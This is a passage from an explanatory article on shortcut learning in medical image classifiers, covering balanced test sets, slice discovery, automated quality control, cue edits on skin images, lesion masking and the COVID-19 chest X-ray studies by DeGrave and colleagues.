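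To test whether the fracture network also used these variables, the team built a test set in which patients with and without fractures were alike in the recorded variables. In an ordinary test set, the two groups differ in age, in how urgently doctors ordered the X-ray and in which machine took it. A network that only infers those variables from the image can't use them to tell the matched groups apart, while a network that detects the break in the bone should still do well.

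| Test set | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.78 |
| Balanced on patient traits | 0.67 |
| Balanced on patient traits and hospital process | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The network had learned almost nothing about fractures that was useful once the recorded variables no longer helped.

Balancing can also make a test harder for legitimate reasons, because it replaces some young, healthy patients with older ones whose hips are more difficult to read. But a fracture is a visible break, so a useful detector should still work to some extent on difficult patients, and the team found no measurable ability in this one after balancing.

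A network can detect even subtle hip fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined another network, from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, with an AUC of 0.994. That AUC was measured on the hospital's own images, so shortcuts could have contributed to it too. However, the network found 99.6% of severely displaced fractures and only 90.0% of subtle ones, as one would expect if it relied on the appearance of the bone. A scanner's signature should be just as clear when the fracture is subtle.

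The balanced test strongly confirms that Badgeley and colleagues' network depended on the recorded variables as a group, but it does not identify a cue in the images. The researchers could do all of this without looking at any X-rays, but only because the hospital had recorded the right variables.

A shortcut based on urgency, like the one based on portable scans, could work at other hospitals and still tell doctors little they didn't already know. It could also mislead them. A doctor who ordered an urgent X-ray because she suspected a fracture might take a high score as an independent second opinion, when the score partly reflects her own suspicion.

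### Sorting images by the model's mistakes

Reviewing mistakes by hand takes a radiologist a long time. Slice discovery methods are designed to shorten the work by searching for "slices", groups of similar images on which a model does unusually badly.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the chest drains. Before a network gives its score, it converts each image into a long list of numbers called a feature vector. The researchers used a standard algorithm, k-means, to divide the pneumothorax images into groups with similar vectors. They tried between two and five groups. For each number of groups, they picked one with a high error rate and one with a low error rate, each with more than 100 images, and kept the pair whose centres were furthest apart.

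Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error group and 17% of those in the high-error group. A radiologist who opened ten images from each would probably see the difference. The algorithm had no information about drains, so this is evidence that it could have led somebody to notice them. But the team could tell that the groups were meaningful because it already knew about the drains and had labeled them beforehand.

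The same procedure failed on MURA, a collection of arm and hand X-rays labeled "normal" or "abnormal". Metal hardware, such as surgical screws, appeared in 29% of the high-error group and 26% of the low-error group, so the clustering barely separated images with hardware from those without. A network may treat two kinds of image differently even when k-means cannot separate their feature vectors. Newer tools that search embeddings, including the one presented in *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), face the same difficulty if the important groups overlap.

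Unusual results for one group of images don't always mean that a model used a shortcut. The MURA network had an AUC of 0.98 for abnormal images with hardware, compared with 0.91 for abnormal images overall. This resembles the drain result, except that MURA counts hardware as an abnormality, so the network was right to use it. A person can't distinguish the two cases from error rates alone and has to know what the label means.

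Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models perform differently for men and women, but had not clearly explained why. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, for example, found higher AUCs for women in their drain experiments and left the reason open. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) looked for an explanation. They used slice discovery to find groups of images on which models for pneumothorax and atelectasis did badly, then looked for what the images in each group had in common.

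For pneumothorax, the shortcut was whether the image showed a drain. For atelectasis, it was the wires of an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity. Drains and wires were not equally common in men and women, and the researchers concluded that this imbalance appeared to cause the difference in performance.

The drain was already a known cue by then. The wires are better evidence that slice discovery can help identify shortcuts, because the sorted images led people to a less familiar cue. The method grouped the images, but people still had to look at them and recognise the wires. Wires are also easy to recognise, and the same researchers might have missed a faint difference in sharpness shared by the images in a slice.

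Some developers use a language model for part of this last step. *LADDER* (2024) matches a classifier's internal features with written descriptions, and a language model then proposes what might be causing the mistakes. Its test data include NIH X-rays with the drains already annotated, which lets researchers check whether the method finds a known shortcut. Success there is little evidence that it would find cues nobody has written about, because a language model can propose only what it has learned from text how to describe.

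### Automated quality control

Developers can also inspect a collection before they train a model on it. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoQC, a set of tools for doing this. AutoQC standardises brightness, removes text and crops borders. It also flags images for a person to review or exclude, and produces a report that developers can compare with the hospital's records. The researchers developed and tested it on 21,862 X-rays, one per patient, from 39 centres in seven countries.

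The text remover worked well on images from hospitals outside its training data. It removed all the text from 88.5% of the images, and another 8.9% had none to remove. It left some text behind in 2.3% and removed nothing in 0.4%. In about one image in 200, it treated jewellery or metal on clothing as text and painted over part of the lung.

Selby and colleagues also showed that text can act as a shortcut. They trained networks to distinguish frontal X-rays from those taken from the side. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the team removed the text from the test images. Networks trained on images without text did well whether or not the test images contained it. The first network had evidently been relying on the text, even though a chest looks very different from the front than from the side. Editing the images confirmed the shortcut, but the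 team already suspected text before the experiment.

Radiologists and data scientists chose which possible spurious correlations AutoQC should check, and they took known problems from earlier studies into account when they divided up the data. AutoQC therefore applies old discoveries to new collections, which is valuable because few teams have a radiologist with time to check 100,000 images for text.

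The tool's quality score flagged only 34.0% of the poor-quality images in the test, mainly because it did not detect scratches or missing pixels, which were particularly common in one COVID-19 collection. Once the researchers excluded images with those defects, it flagged all the remaining poor-quality images. A developer who relied on the score alone could have trained a COVID-19 model on that collection without any warning about the scratches. Scratches that appear mostly in one source can become a shortcut.

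### What people overlook

Human inspectors have the same weakness. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that experts can leave out an important subgroup when they list subgroups in advance, and may not notice a dangerous but rare one when they review mistakes. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) set out to test a commercial pneumothorax detector separately on patients with and without drains, with broken bones, with air under the skin and in different positions. The list is sensible, but it includes only factors that somebody already knew might matter.

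Records don't reliably reveal shortcuts, because hospitals keep them for other purposes and fill them in unevenly. Selby and colleagues checked a field in the image files that should describe the type of scan. It stated the direction of the X-ray in only 56.5% of 22,274 files. Where it did, sorting by this field would have filed 2.9% of the images as frontal when they were taken from the side. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the groups on which medical models fail don't always correspond to anything in the available records. Badgeley and colleagues could balance their test set by scanner because they knew which scanner had taken each image. They could not have run the test on a public collection that omits this information.

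In her doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, Oakden-Rayner (2021) nonetheless relies on people rather than technical fixes to find the weak points of medical models. The drains support her approach, because she found them by looking at the images in one collection, while rising AUCs could have hidden the problem for years. But a drain is several centimetres long and has an obvious medical meaning. Zech also found inverted colours, which anybody can see, when manually reviewing the Mount Sinai images. In the NIH images, by contrast, a network could usually identify the hospital from one small square, where a radiologist would probably see only an ordinary part of a chest X-ray.

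## Changing the image on purpose

Even a cue that no radiologist would notice is in the pixels, so experimenters can test for it by changing the image in one of two ways. In a cue edit, they add or remove a suspected cue, such as an ink line, and leave the lesion alone. In a lesion-removal test, they cover the lesion, or whatever part of the body a doctor would examine, and check whether a network can still predict the diagnosis from the rest of the image.

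Editing a cue in an image gives causal evidence about the model. A trained network returns the same score whenever it gets the same pixels, so if two versions of a photograph differ only in an ink line and get different scores, the ink line caused the difference. Comparing patients with and without chest drains does not guarantee that the drain caused a difference in scores, because the patients also differ in many other ways.

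Researchers can run a lesion-removal test without suspecting a particular cue, as long as they know where the disease appears, but it proves less than a test that changes a suspected cue. They usually train a new network on images with the lesion covered. If that network does better than chance, something outside the lesion predicts the label. A network trained on whole images might still ignore that information, because it can use the lesion instead.

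The AUC can still mislead when the original network is run on covered images, because it depends only on how the images rank. Suppose a network's output is the sum of a lesion score from 0 to 0.99 and a background score from 0 to 0.01. While the lesion is visible, the background almost never affects the ranking. Once a black box covers every lesion, the lesion score is the same for all images and the background alone decides the ranking. If the background score ranks 75% of pairs correctly, the AUC is 0.75, the same as for a network that gave the background half the weight.

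### Ink on the skin

The best-known cue edit comes from dermatologists in Germany. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial network approved as a medical device for the European market. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, close-up photographs taken through a lighted magnifier. The team photographed 130 lesions (107 nevi, or ordinary moles, and 23 melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer). They photographed each one with and without markings in gentian violet, the dye in surgical skin markers. For a third set, they cropped the images around the lesion to remove the ink.

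The counts in this table follow from the percentages that the team reported.

| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 nevi) | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Ink raised the network's melanoma scores and added 41 false alarms. Two photographs of the same mole can also differ slightly in angle or lighting, but these differences should raise scores about as often as they lower them. They can't plausibly explain so many extra false alarms, so the result strongly confirms that the network depended on the ink.

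The AUC fell much less than the specificity. Every lesion in the marked set had ink, so the scores of melanomas and nevi rose together and their ranking stayed mostly the same. In a clinic where only some lesions have ink, a marked nevus could score higher than an unmarked melanoma, and the AUC could fall further. If doctors at that clinic mostly marked melanomas, the ink would instead raise the AUC.

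The cropped images produced 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for unmarked skin. If cropping had only removed the ink, these results should have matched. But cropping also removed the surrounding skin and made the lesion fill more of the frame, and either change could have reduced the false alarms. The marked and unmarked photographs are therefore a better comparison for judging the effect of the ink.

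Winkler and colleagues must have suspected ink before they ran the network, because someone had to draw on the skin first. They stated only the general aim of exploring the limits of such networks before doctors use them widely. Ink was already a known problem in skin images. *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2016 overview by Mishra and Celebi for a list of visible artifacts that includes marker ink and rulers. The suspicion therefore probably came from knowing how clinics take photographs, though a puzzling false alarm may also have prompted the study.

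The team also made heatmaps estimating how strongly the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. These linked the blue markings to the extra false alarms. The researchers had already chosen the cue and drawn it themselves, so the heatmaps illustrated the result but were not how the team identified the ink as a cue.

The reason the network responded to ink is less certain. Winkler and colleagues suggest that markings may have been more common on melanomas in its training images, which would make ink a shortcut in the full sense. Some melanomas contain blue areas, so the network might also have mistaken violet dye for part of the disease. Drawing on the skin tests how a network responds to ink, but only inspecting the training images could show where it learned that response.

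### Scale bars

The same group then ran the closest thing to a controlled test of the Stanford ruler story. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial network trained on more than 150,000 images. They again used 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. This time they digitally superimposed scale bars from different manufacturers, making six edited versions of each image in which everything outside the bar stayed the same.

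Without a scale bar, the network misclassified 13 of the 107 harmless moles as melanoma, a specificity of 87.9%, and had an AUC of 0.953. Four of the six bars significantly lowered its specificity, to between 0% and 43.9%. With each of these four, it misclassified at least 60 harmless moles, and with the worst it misclassified all 107. No bar significantly changed its sensitivity. Two bars also significantly lowered the AUC, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is close to guessing.

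A measuring scale can therefore make a network classify harmless moles as melanoma, as in the ruler story. This doesn't show that rulers had that effect on the Stanford network, and a printed scale bar is not quite the same as a ruler laid on the skin.

The results also fit poorly with the usual explanation, that networks learn to associate measurement with malignancy. A network that had learned this rule should have responded to all six bars, but two had no significant effect on specificity. The network seems more likely to have responded to how particular bars looked. Perhaps one manufacturer's bar appeared mostly on melanomas in the training images, or some bars were so unfamiliar that they disrupted the calculation.

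### Hiding the lesion

Bissoto and colleagues instead hid the lesion in stages. They used 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection of skin images, and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They first blacked out the pixels inside the lesion, which left its silhouette. They then put a black rectangle over the silhouette, which hid the border but still indicated the lesion's size. Finally, they enlarged the rectangles to at least 250 by 250 pixels, about 70% of the 299-by-299 image. For each stage, they trained new networks and tested them on images altered in the same way.

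Bissoto, Valle and Avila list the AUCs in a follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020). They also add a control, repeating every stage after replacing everything outside the lesion with the corresponding part of an average training image.

| Test images | Whole lesion | Silhouette | Rectangle | Large rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | 0.863 | 0.773 | 0.771 | 0.711 |
| ISIC, background replaced | 0.815 | 0.727 | 0.670 | 0.598 |
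| Atlas | 0.835 | 0.723 | 0.713 | 0.715 |
| Atlas, background replaced | 0.771 | 0.690 | 0.672 | 0.641 |

The networks in all four rows learned from ISIC images. Even with the large rectangle in place, the AUC was 0.71 on both collections. Bissoto and colleagues call this shocking and note that it exceeds the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists achieved in another study, but the comparison means little because the dermatologists assessed a different set of 100 images. The researchers also trained and tested a network on completely black images. Its AUC was 0.50, equal to chance, so the procedure itself was not producing the result.

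However, the rectangle carries some of the information. The networks still did better than chance when a rectangle covered the lesion and the background was an average image, even though almost nothing varies in such images except the rectangle's size and position. The large rectangles were supposed to hide the lesion's size, but the researchers kept the original rectangle when a lesion needed an even bigger one, and they centred each large rectangle on the lesion. Melanomas are usually larger than harmless moles, so a very large rectangle is a medical clue.

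The excess over 0.5 gives a rough idea of how much this matters. On ISIC images with the large rectangle, the excess was 0.211 with the real background and 0.098 without it, so the rectangle alone could account for nearly half. On the Atlas, the rectangle could account for about two-thirds (0.141 of 0.215), although software drew the Atlas outlines and may have left bits of lesion showing. The real background adds something, but less than the headline result suggests.

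What the background adds might not be a shortcut either. In 2019 Bissoto and colleagues thought the visible edges were unlikely to hold medical information, because the standard diagnostic rules don't use them. But in 2020 they acknowledged that the skin around a lesion might provide legitimate context for a diagnosis.

Bissoto and colleagues also tried to identify the cue that the lesion-removal test had led them to suspect. They labeled the 3,466 images in both collections by hand for seven artifacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. None had more than a modest correlation with malignancy, so the cue remained unidentified. They suggest that the networks may combine many weak cues or, as they think more likely, use differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see.

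The follow-up also shows why a network trained on covered images can't reliably substitute for an ordinary one. For sample images, the researchers checked which other images each network represented most similarly. Networks trained on images with rectangles grouped them largely by the lesion's size and position. The network trained on whole images used more varied features, and its groups mixed lesions of different sizes and positions.

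A result from 2019 suggests that ordinary networks may have gained little from some lesions. The Atlas grades its cases by how difficult they are to diagnose. In the most difficult group, hiding the lesion made almost no difference to the networks' performance, which was above chance with or without it.

### Lungs and optic discs

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They trained networks on five versions of the images: the whole X-ray, the X-ray with the lungs removed along their outline, the X-ray with a rectangle containing the lungs removed, only the lungs, and only the rectangle. They then tested each network on all five versions.

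Every network did well on images with the same covering as its training images. The AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93 for fluid around the lungs. It was at least 0.74 for pneumonia, even when the whole rectangle was missing. As a baseline, the researchers predicted the same labels from the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray, and got AUCs of 0.72 for fluid and 0.60 for pneumonia. The area outside the rectangle must therefore contain information beyond those three facts.

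Some of this information could be medical. Fluid collects around the lung, partly outside its outline, and an enlarged heart remains visible when only the lungs are missing. To check this, the team asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read a sample of the images. He found only 2 of the 35 cases of disease in images without lungs, one of them an enlarged heart. That suggests a doctor would not use most of the remaining information. But he also found the whole X-rays difficult, partly because nobody told him the direction of the X-ray, so the missing lungs only partly explain his low score.

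For all five conditions, the networks trained on whole X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. For three of the conditions, their AUC on the isolated lungs was near or below chance. This is worrying, although the AUC does not measure how much the networks rely on the area outside the lungs when the lungs are visible. Sourget and colleagues describe their method as a way to assess the risk of shortcut learning, and say that further analysis is needed to establish whether it is present.

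To look for specific cues, they used SHAP, which covers patches of an image in many combinations to estimate how much each patch contributes to the score. In one X-ray, a pacemaker raised the score for an enlarged heart. Patients with enlarged hearts may be more likely to have a pacemaker, but the pacemaker doesn't cause the enlargement, so it is a plausible shortcut, like chest drains. In images without lungs, SHAP highlighted areas at the edges that had no apparent meaning.

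The results for eye photographs looked much better at first. The researchers trained networks to detect glaucoma in Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 images. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested on the disc alone had an AUC of 0.78. The AUC fell to 0.58 for networks trained and tested on images with the disc removed, and to 0.44 when a rectangle also hid the disc's shape. Networks that detect glaucoma from the disc should produce this pattern.

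Sourget and colleagues then slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in the images of one class only, and the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. They concluded that disc size affected the network's output. The ratio between parts of the disc indicates glaucoma, but the size of the whole disc does not. A network can therefore rely on a shortcut within the medically relevant part of the image. Lesion-removal tests would not reveal such a shortcut, because they remove it along with the lesion.

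### Unfamiliar images

Enlarging the opening also exposed a thin ring of ordinary retina around the disc, which was absent from the disc-only network's training images. The network's scores may have changed because of this ring rather than because the disc seemed larger.

The same objection applies to other edited images. Bissoto and colleagues warn that filling part of an image with a solid colour can introduce unknown patterns that confuse a network. The network's score may then reflect the black patch more than the missing lesion. Sourget and colleagues also note that cutting out the lungs may disturb features along their edges.

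Their own measurements show how much this might matter. They compared the feature vectors the whole-image network produced before and after each edit, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.90 for X-rays without lungs and 0.76 for isolated lungs. The network may therefore have done badly on isolated lungs partly because those images were less familiar. Unfamiliarity can't explain all the results, though. Removing the optic disc hardly changed the feature vectors (0.97) and isolating it changed them a great deal (0.69), but the results for glaucoma did not follow that order.

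Training and testing a network on images covered in the same way removes the problem, but the researchers are then no longer testing the original model. Selby and colleagues got around this in their text-removal experiment by testing two networks, one trained on X-rays with text and one trained on X-rays without it. The second network's good results showed that the edited X-rays still contained enough information to classify them.

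Changing both the hospital and the kind of image can make a result impossible to interpret. Sourget and colleagues tested their PadChest networks on 22,004 whole images from the NIH, and the networks trained on images without lungs had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.63. Because both the hospital and the kind of image were new to these networks, the low AUCs can't establish whether the cues outside the lungs were specific to the Spanish collection. Most of the networks trained only on lungs also did little better than chance.

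A less disruptive edit also helps, such as using an average background, as Bissoto and colleagues did, instead of a black one. Photographs of real ink on real skin are better still, because doctors mark lesions and a network in a clinic will receive such images. Even if the network in the 2019 study raised false alarms only because ink was unfamiliar, those errors would still affect patients.

Comparing several similar edits can show whether any foreign object would have the same effect. Two of the six scale bars did not significantly change specificity, so adding a bar was not enough by itself to disrupt the network. In COVID-19 X-rays, other researchers blanked out the lungs, while one team swapped the text markers between images so every edited image still had a familiar kind of marker.

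## COVID-19 radiograph models, examined by several methods

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee swapped the text markers between X-rays near the end of a longer investigation of COVID-19 models at the University of Washington. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a preprint in 2020 and a journal article in 2021, they used external tests, saliency maps, generated images and deliberate edits. Because they applied these methods to models of the same kind, it is unusually easy to compare what each one adds.

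Doctors normally diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Developers hoped a chest X-ray classifier could help where tests were scarce, or where a patient seemed to have the disease despite a negative result. Within months of the outbreak, they were reporting very accurate models.

### One source for the sick, another for the healthy

Developers had few COVID-19 X-rays to train on. Most took them from a public repository that Cohen and two colleagues had assembled from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. Developers usually took their COVID-negative X-rays from older collections.

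Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, describe several of the resulting datasets. For one, Narin and colleagues combined 50 COVID-19 images from Cohen's repository with 50 healthy ones from the data-sharing site Kaggle, and they reported an accuracy of 98%. The Kaggle images show children, whose ages Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) give as one to five in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, a systematic review of COVID-19 models. A network could do very well on those 100 images by telling small children from adults.

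In the two-hospital example at the start, a model that recognised only the hospital had an AUC of 0.79, because each hospital had both sick and healthy patients. If every positive image comes from source A and every negative one from source B, then

$$P(\text{COVID-19} \mid A) = 1, \qquad P(\text{COVID-19} \mid B) = 0,$$

and a model that recognises only the source has an AUC of 1 on the internal test. DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding. Any consistent difference between the sources can then serve as a shortcut, whether it is the typeface of a marker, the way software compressed the files or the patients' age.

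Worst-case confounding also rules out the checks that exposed some earlier shortcuts. A reader can break down Zech and colleagues' pneumonia results by hospital, but nobody can calculate an AUC within a source that contains only one class. Researchers also can't balance a test set by source, the way Badgeley and colleagues balanced theirs by scanner. DeGrave and colleagues point out that training methods that push a network to discard information about an image's source fail too, because a network that discards everything that separates the two sources must also discard the disease.

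A few teams avoided the problem by collecting both classes themselves. Maguolo and Nanni cite Castiglioni and colleagues, who trained on 250 positive and 250 negative images from a private dataset and got an AUC of 0.80 on 110 other images. This was much worse than most results reported at the time. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but one would expect a gap in this direction if mixing sources had made the task easier.

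### Hiding the lungs

In a paper first posted in April 2020 and later revised, Maguolo and Nanni tested how easily a network could identify an image's source with most of the lungs hidden. They used four collections: 144 COVID-19 images from Cohen's repository, the NIH images, CheXpert and the Kaggle images of children. They scaled each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, then blacked out a central square 300 pixels wide. They trained AlexNet, an older image network, to identify which collection each masked image came from.

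They also kept all the COVID-19 images from each doctor together in either the training set or the test set, as far as the records allowed. Otherwise the network could have recognised a hospital in the test from X-rays it had seen in training.

The table gives the AUC for telling the COVID-19 images from each of the other collections. The last column gives the lowest AUC among pairs of the other three collections.

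| Black square | COVID-19 / NIH | COVID-19 / CheXpert | COVID-19 / children | Lowest among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pixels | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| 270 pixels | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.990 | 0.996 |
| 240 pixels, after standardising | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

A smaller square leaves more of the image visible, but the AUCs did not rise, so the outer border must already have contained nearly everything the network needed. For the last row, Maguolo and Nanni evened out the contrast and cropped the images to similar proportions, because both seemed to differ between collections, but this hardly helped. The sources evidently differ in many other ways too.

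The COVID-19 images were the hardest to recognise. With the largest square, the network assigned only 88 of the 144 to the right collection. The AUCs were high mainly because the network seldom assigned images from other collections to the COVID-19 collection.

In a second experiment, still with the lungs hidden, Maguolo and Nanni trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from two of the other collections, then tested it on COVID-19 images and the collection they had left out. The AUC fell to 0.68 when they left out the NIH images, 0.62 when they left out CheXpert and 0.36 when they left out the children's images. The network labeled nearly every image as COVID-19.

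An AUC of 0.36 is worse than guessing, and Maguolo and Nanni have a plausible explanation. Doctors all over the world had contributed to the COVID-19 repository, so its images varied in appearance, while the images within each of the other collections looked alike. The network seems to have learned what the two negative collections looked like and treated everything else as COVID-19. The children's X-rays were less like those two collections than the COVID-19 images were, so they got higher COVID-19 scores. Roberts and colleagues mention only the 0.68, as evidence that a network could "diagnose" COVID-19 without lungs. The 0.36 is more informative because it gives a clue to what the network had learned.

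Maguolo and Nanni concluded that COVID-19 networks were learning patterns unrelated to the disease. Their experiments don't fully support this because, as in the tests with covered skin lesions, the networks were trained on what remained of the images after part was covered. Maguolo and Nanni never tested a COVID-19 classifier on whole X-rays. They did show that a high score on a mixed-source dataset was no evidence that a classifier worked, and they sensibly suggested that every such paper should also report how well a network can recognise the source.

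Cropping an image to the lungs may not solve the problem, because the area that Maguolo and Nanni covered with a black square could also identify the source. They therefore call their results a minimum. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a later system by Bassi and Attux that isolated the lungs before classifying them. Its heatmaps agreed with the areas that radiologists considered important, but Bassi and Attux still found signs of bias from the databases.

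### Rebuilding the models and testing them elsewhere

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee also began with how developers had assembled the data. According to the Allen School (2021), the university's computer science school, they reasoned that the shortage of COVID-19 images made worst-case confounding likely, and so suspected that the published models relied on shortcuts. They therefore had this suspicion before they looked at any saliency map. They had previously worked on making pneumonia classifiers more robust, and they knew the studies by Zech and by Maguolo and Nanni.

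DeGrave told Physics World that developers released instructions instead of trained networks, and that randomness in training means the same instructions can produce many different networks. The team therefore built a representative model and hundreds of variations on it. Their results apply to the published models only as far as these reconstructions resemble them.

DeGrave and colleagues trained models on two datasets. The first was built in the usual way, with 408 COVID-19 images from Cohen's repository and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The second came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from BIMCV-COVID-19+ and 96,270 negative images from PadChest. One research group had published both Spanish collections, so DeGrave's team expected fewer differences between them than between the sources of the first dataset.

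Models trained in the usual way did very well on held-out images of the same kind but lost half of their predictive performance on the Valencia images. The Allen School describes this as accuracy falling by half, which would make a nearly perfect classifier no better than chance. The study measured performance by AUC, so "half" more likely refers to the part of the AUC above 0.5, which would mean a fall from close to 1 to about 0.75.

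The external test showed that much of the apparent performance of whole-image COVID-19 models did not transfer to new data. Maguolo and Nanni did not have this evidence.

The reverse test was more surprising. Models trained on the Valencia images also did well on images from the same dataset and badly on the other dataset. Maguolo and Nanni had suggested looking for negative images that resembled the COVID-19 ones, and images from a single region seemed likely to be similar. However, the negative images, from PadChest, came from one hospital, while the positive images came from several and were taken in a later period. Source still predicted the label perfectly, and the remaining differences were apparently enough for the models to tell the sources apart.

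### Other explanations for the fall

The team also tested several explanations that did not involve shortcuts. Because some researchers had argued that large networks are especially prone to learning spurious correlations, DeGrave and colleagues trained AlexNet and a much simpler model, a logistic regression on 1,024 features from a network trained only on everyday photographs. Neither transferred better than the main model, which predicted 14 other findings alongside COVID-19. Training the main model on COVID-19 alone did not help either.

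Labels were a more serious possibility, since Cohen and colleagues had blamed them for much of the poor transfer between X-ray collections. Most of the repository's COVID-19 images came from publications, so they probably showed visible disease. The Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have a normal X-ray. Even a model that had learned what the disease looks like could not find it in such an image. The team therefore relabeled the Valencia images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

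This check removes the invisible cases, but the visible ones may still have been milder in Valencia. Roberts and colleagues consider it likely that publications favour severe or unusual cases. Maguolo and Nanni cite a Spanish study by Tabik and colleagues in which accuracy was 97% for severe cases, 88% for moderate ones and 66% for mild ones. Milder cases could therefore explain part of the fall in performance that DeGrave and colleagues measured. They were right to call shortcuts the best remaining explanation, but it is less certain that shortcuts explain the whole fall.

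### Saliency maps suggest the cues

The external tests could not reveal which cues the models used. To look for them, the team made saliency maps with a method called Expected Gradients. It compares the X-ray with many negative images from the training set and estimates how much each pixel's difference from them contributes to the score:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\right].$$

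Here $x$ is the X-ray, $x'$ is a randomly chosen negative image, $f$ is the model's output and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend of the two images. The derivative measures how sensitive the output is to pixel $i$ at that blend. A pixel gets a large value if it differs from the same pixel in the negative images and the output is sensitive to it.

Some maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted the left and right markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative sources, or arrows and other annotations found only in the COVID-19 repository. In one COVID-19 X-ray the brightest regions were the bottom corners, and in another only the diaphragm stood out. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in these places. DeGrave and colleagues suggest that the edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart reflect how staff positioned the patient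 and whether the X-rays passed through the body from front to back or back to front.

The maps gave the team a list of candidate cues. Zech and colleagues had already published heatmaps highlighting markers, but shoulders were a less familiar cue. The maps highlighted shoulders and collarbones in positive images but not in negative ones. By comparing images, the researchers also noticed that shoulders tended to sit at the upper border in positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. This led them to guess that the models relied on shoulders appearing in the top corners.

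DeGrave and colleagues also averaged all the images in each collection. The averages show consistent differences in the markers and in the brightness of the borders. Averaging requires no classifier, so anyone who suspected the datasets could have found at least these two cues this way. But averages can't show whether a model responds to a cue, and they would blur an arrow that appears in a different place in each image.

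### Translating one kind of X-ray into the other

Next the team used CycleGAN, a method for translating images of one kind into another. One network, $G$, turns negative X-rays into images that look like the positive ones, while a further network tries to tell its output from real positive X-rays. As each improves, the translations become more convincing. Another network, $F$, does the reverse, and training encourages

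$$F(G(x)) \approx x,$$

so that $G$ can't just replace every X-ray with an unrelated one. Comparing an X-ray with its translation then shows what $G$ changed.

The translations made the lungs more opaque when adding COVID-19 and clearer when removing it, as a radiologist would expect. They also frequently added or removed markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the borders. A translation shows a specific change, such as a marker disappearing, while a saliency map only highlights the region that matters.

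CycleGAN learned from the two sets of images without access to the classifiers. Its translations show how the datasets differ, but a classifier might not use any given one of those differences. On their own, the translations are closer to data inspection than to an explanation of the model.

The team therefore ran the translated images through the classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class. This shows that the changes together affected the classification, but not which change was responsible, because each translation could alter the lungs, markers and borders at once. Even a classifier that relied entirely on the lungs could assign an image to the opposite class if the translation made the lungs opaque.

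The translations included changes large enough to reverse the classifiers' answers. DeGrave and colleagues infer that the translations altered most of the features their classifiers used. That may be true, but it is a less safe conclusion because a few important changes could have been enough. The team needed to change one cue at a time to find out whether a marker mattered.

### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

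The researchers swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. They then moved the shoulders and collarbones of a negative X-ray to its top corners and compared the effect with that of moving random patches to the same corners.

They report the effects in log odds. The odds are the probability of COVID-19 divided by the probability of no COVID-19, and an increase of 1 in the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The last two columns below follow from the changes and p-values in the preprint.

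| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | −5.63 | divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | +13.85 | multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative image's shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

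A change of 13.85 would raise a predicted probability of one in a thousand to 99.9%. Because the swap changed only the marker, it confirmed that the model depended on that cue, which neither the maps nor the translations could do. The unnatural edges of a pasted rectangle can't explain the result, because almost all the random patches had a smaller effect than the marker.

Four random patches nonetheless raised the negative image's score more than the marker did. They may have overlapped the marker or contained another cue. In any case, the model was sensitive to more than one small part of the image.

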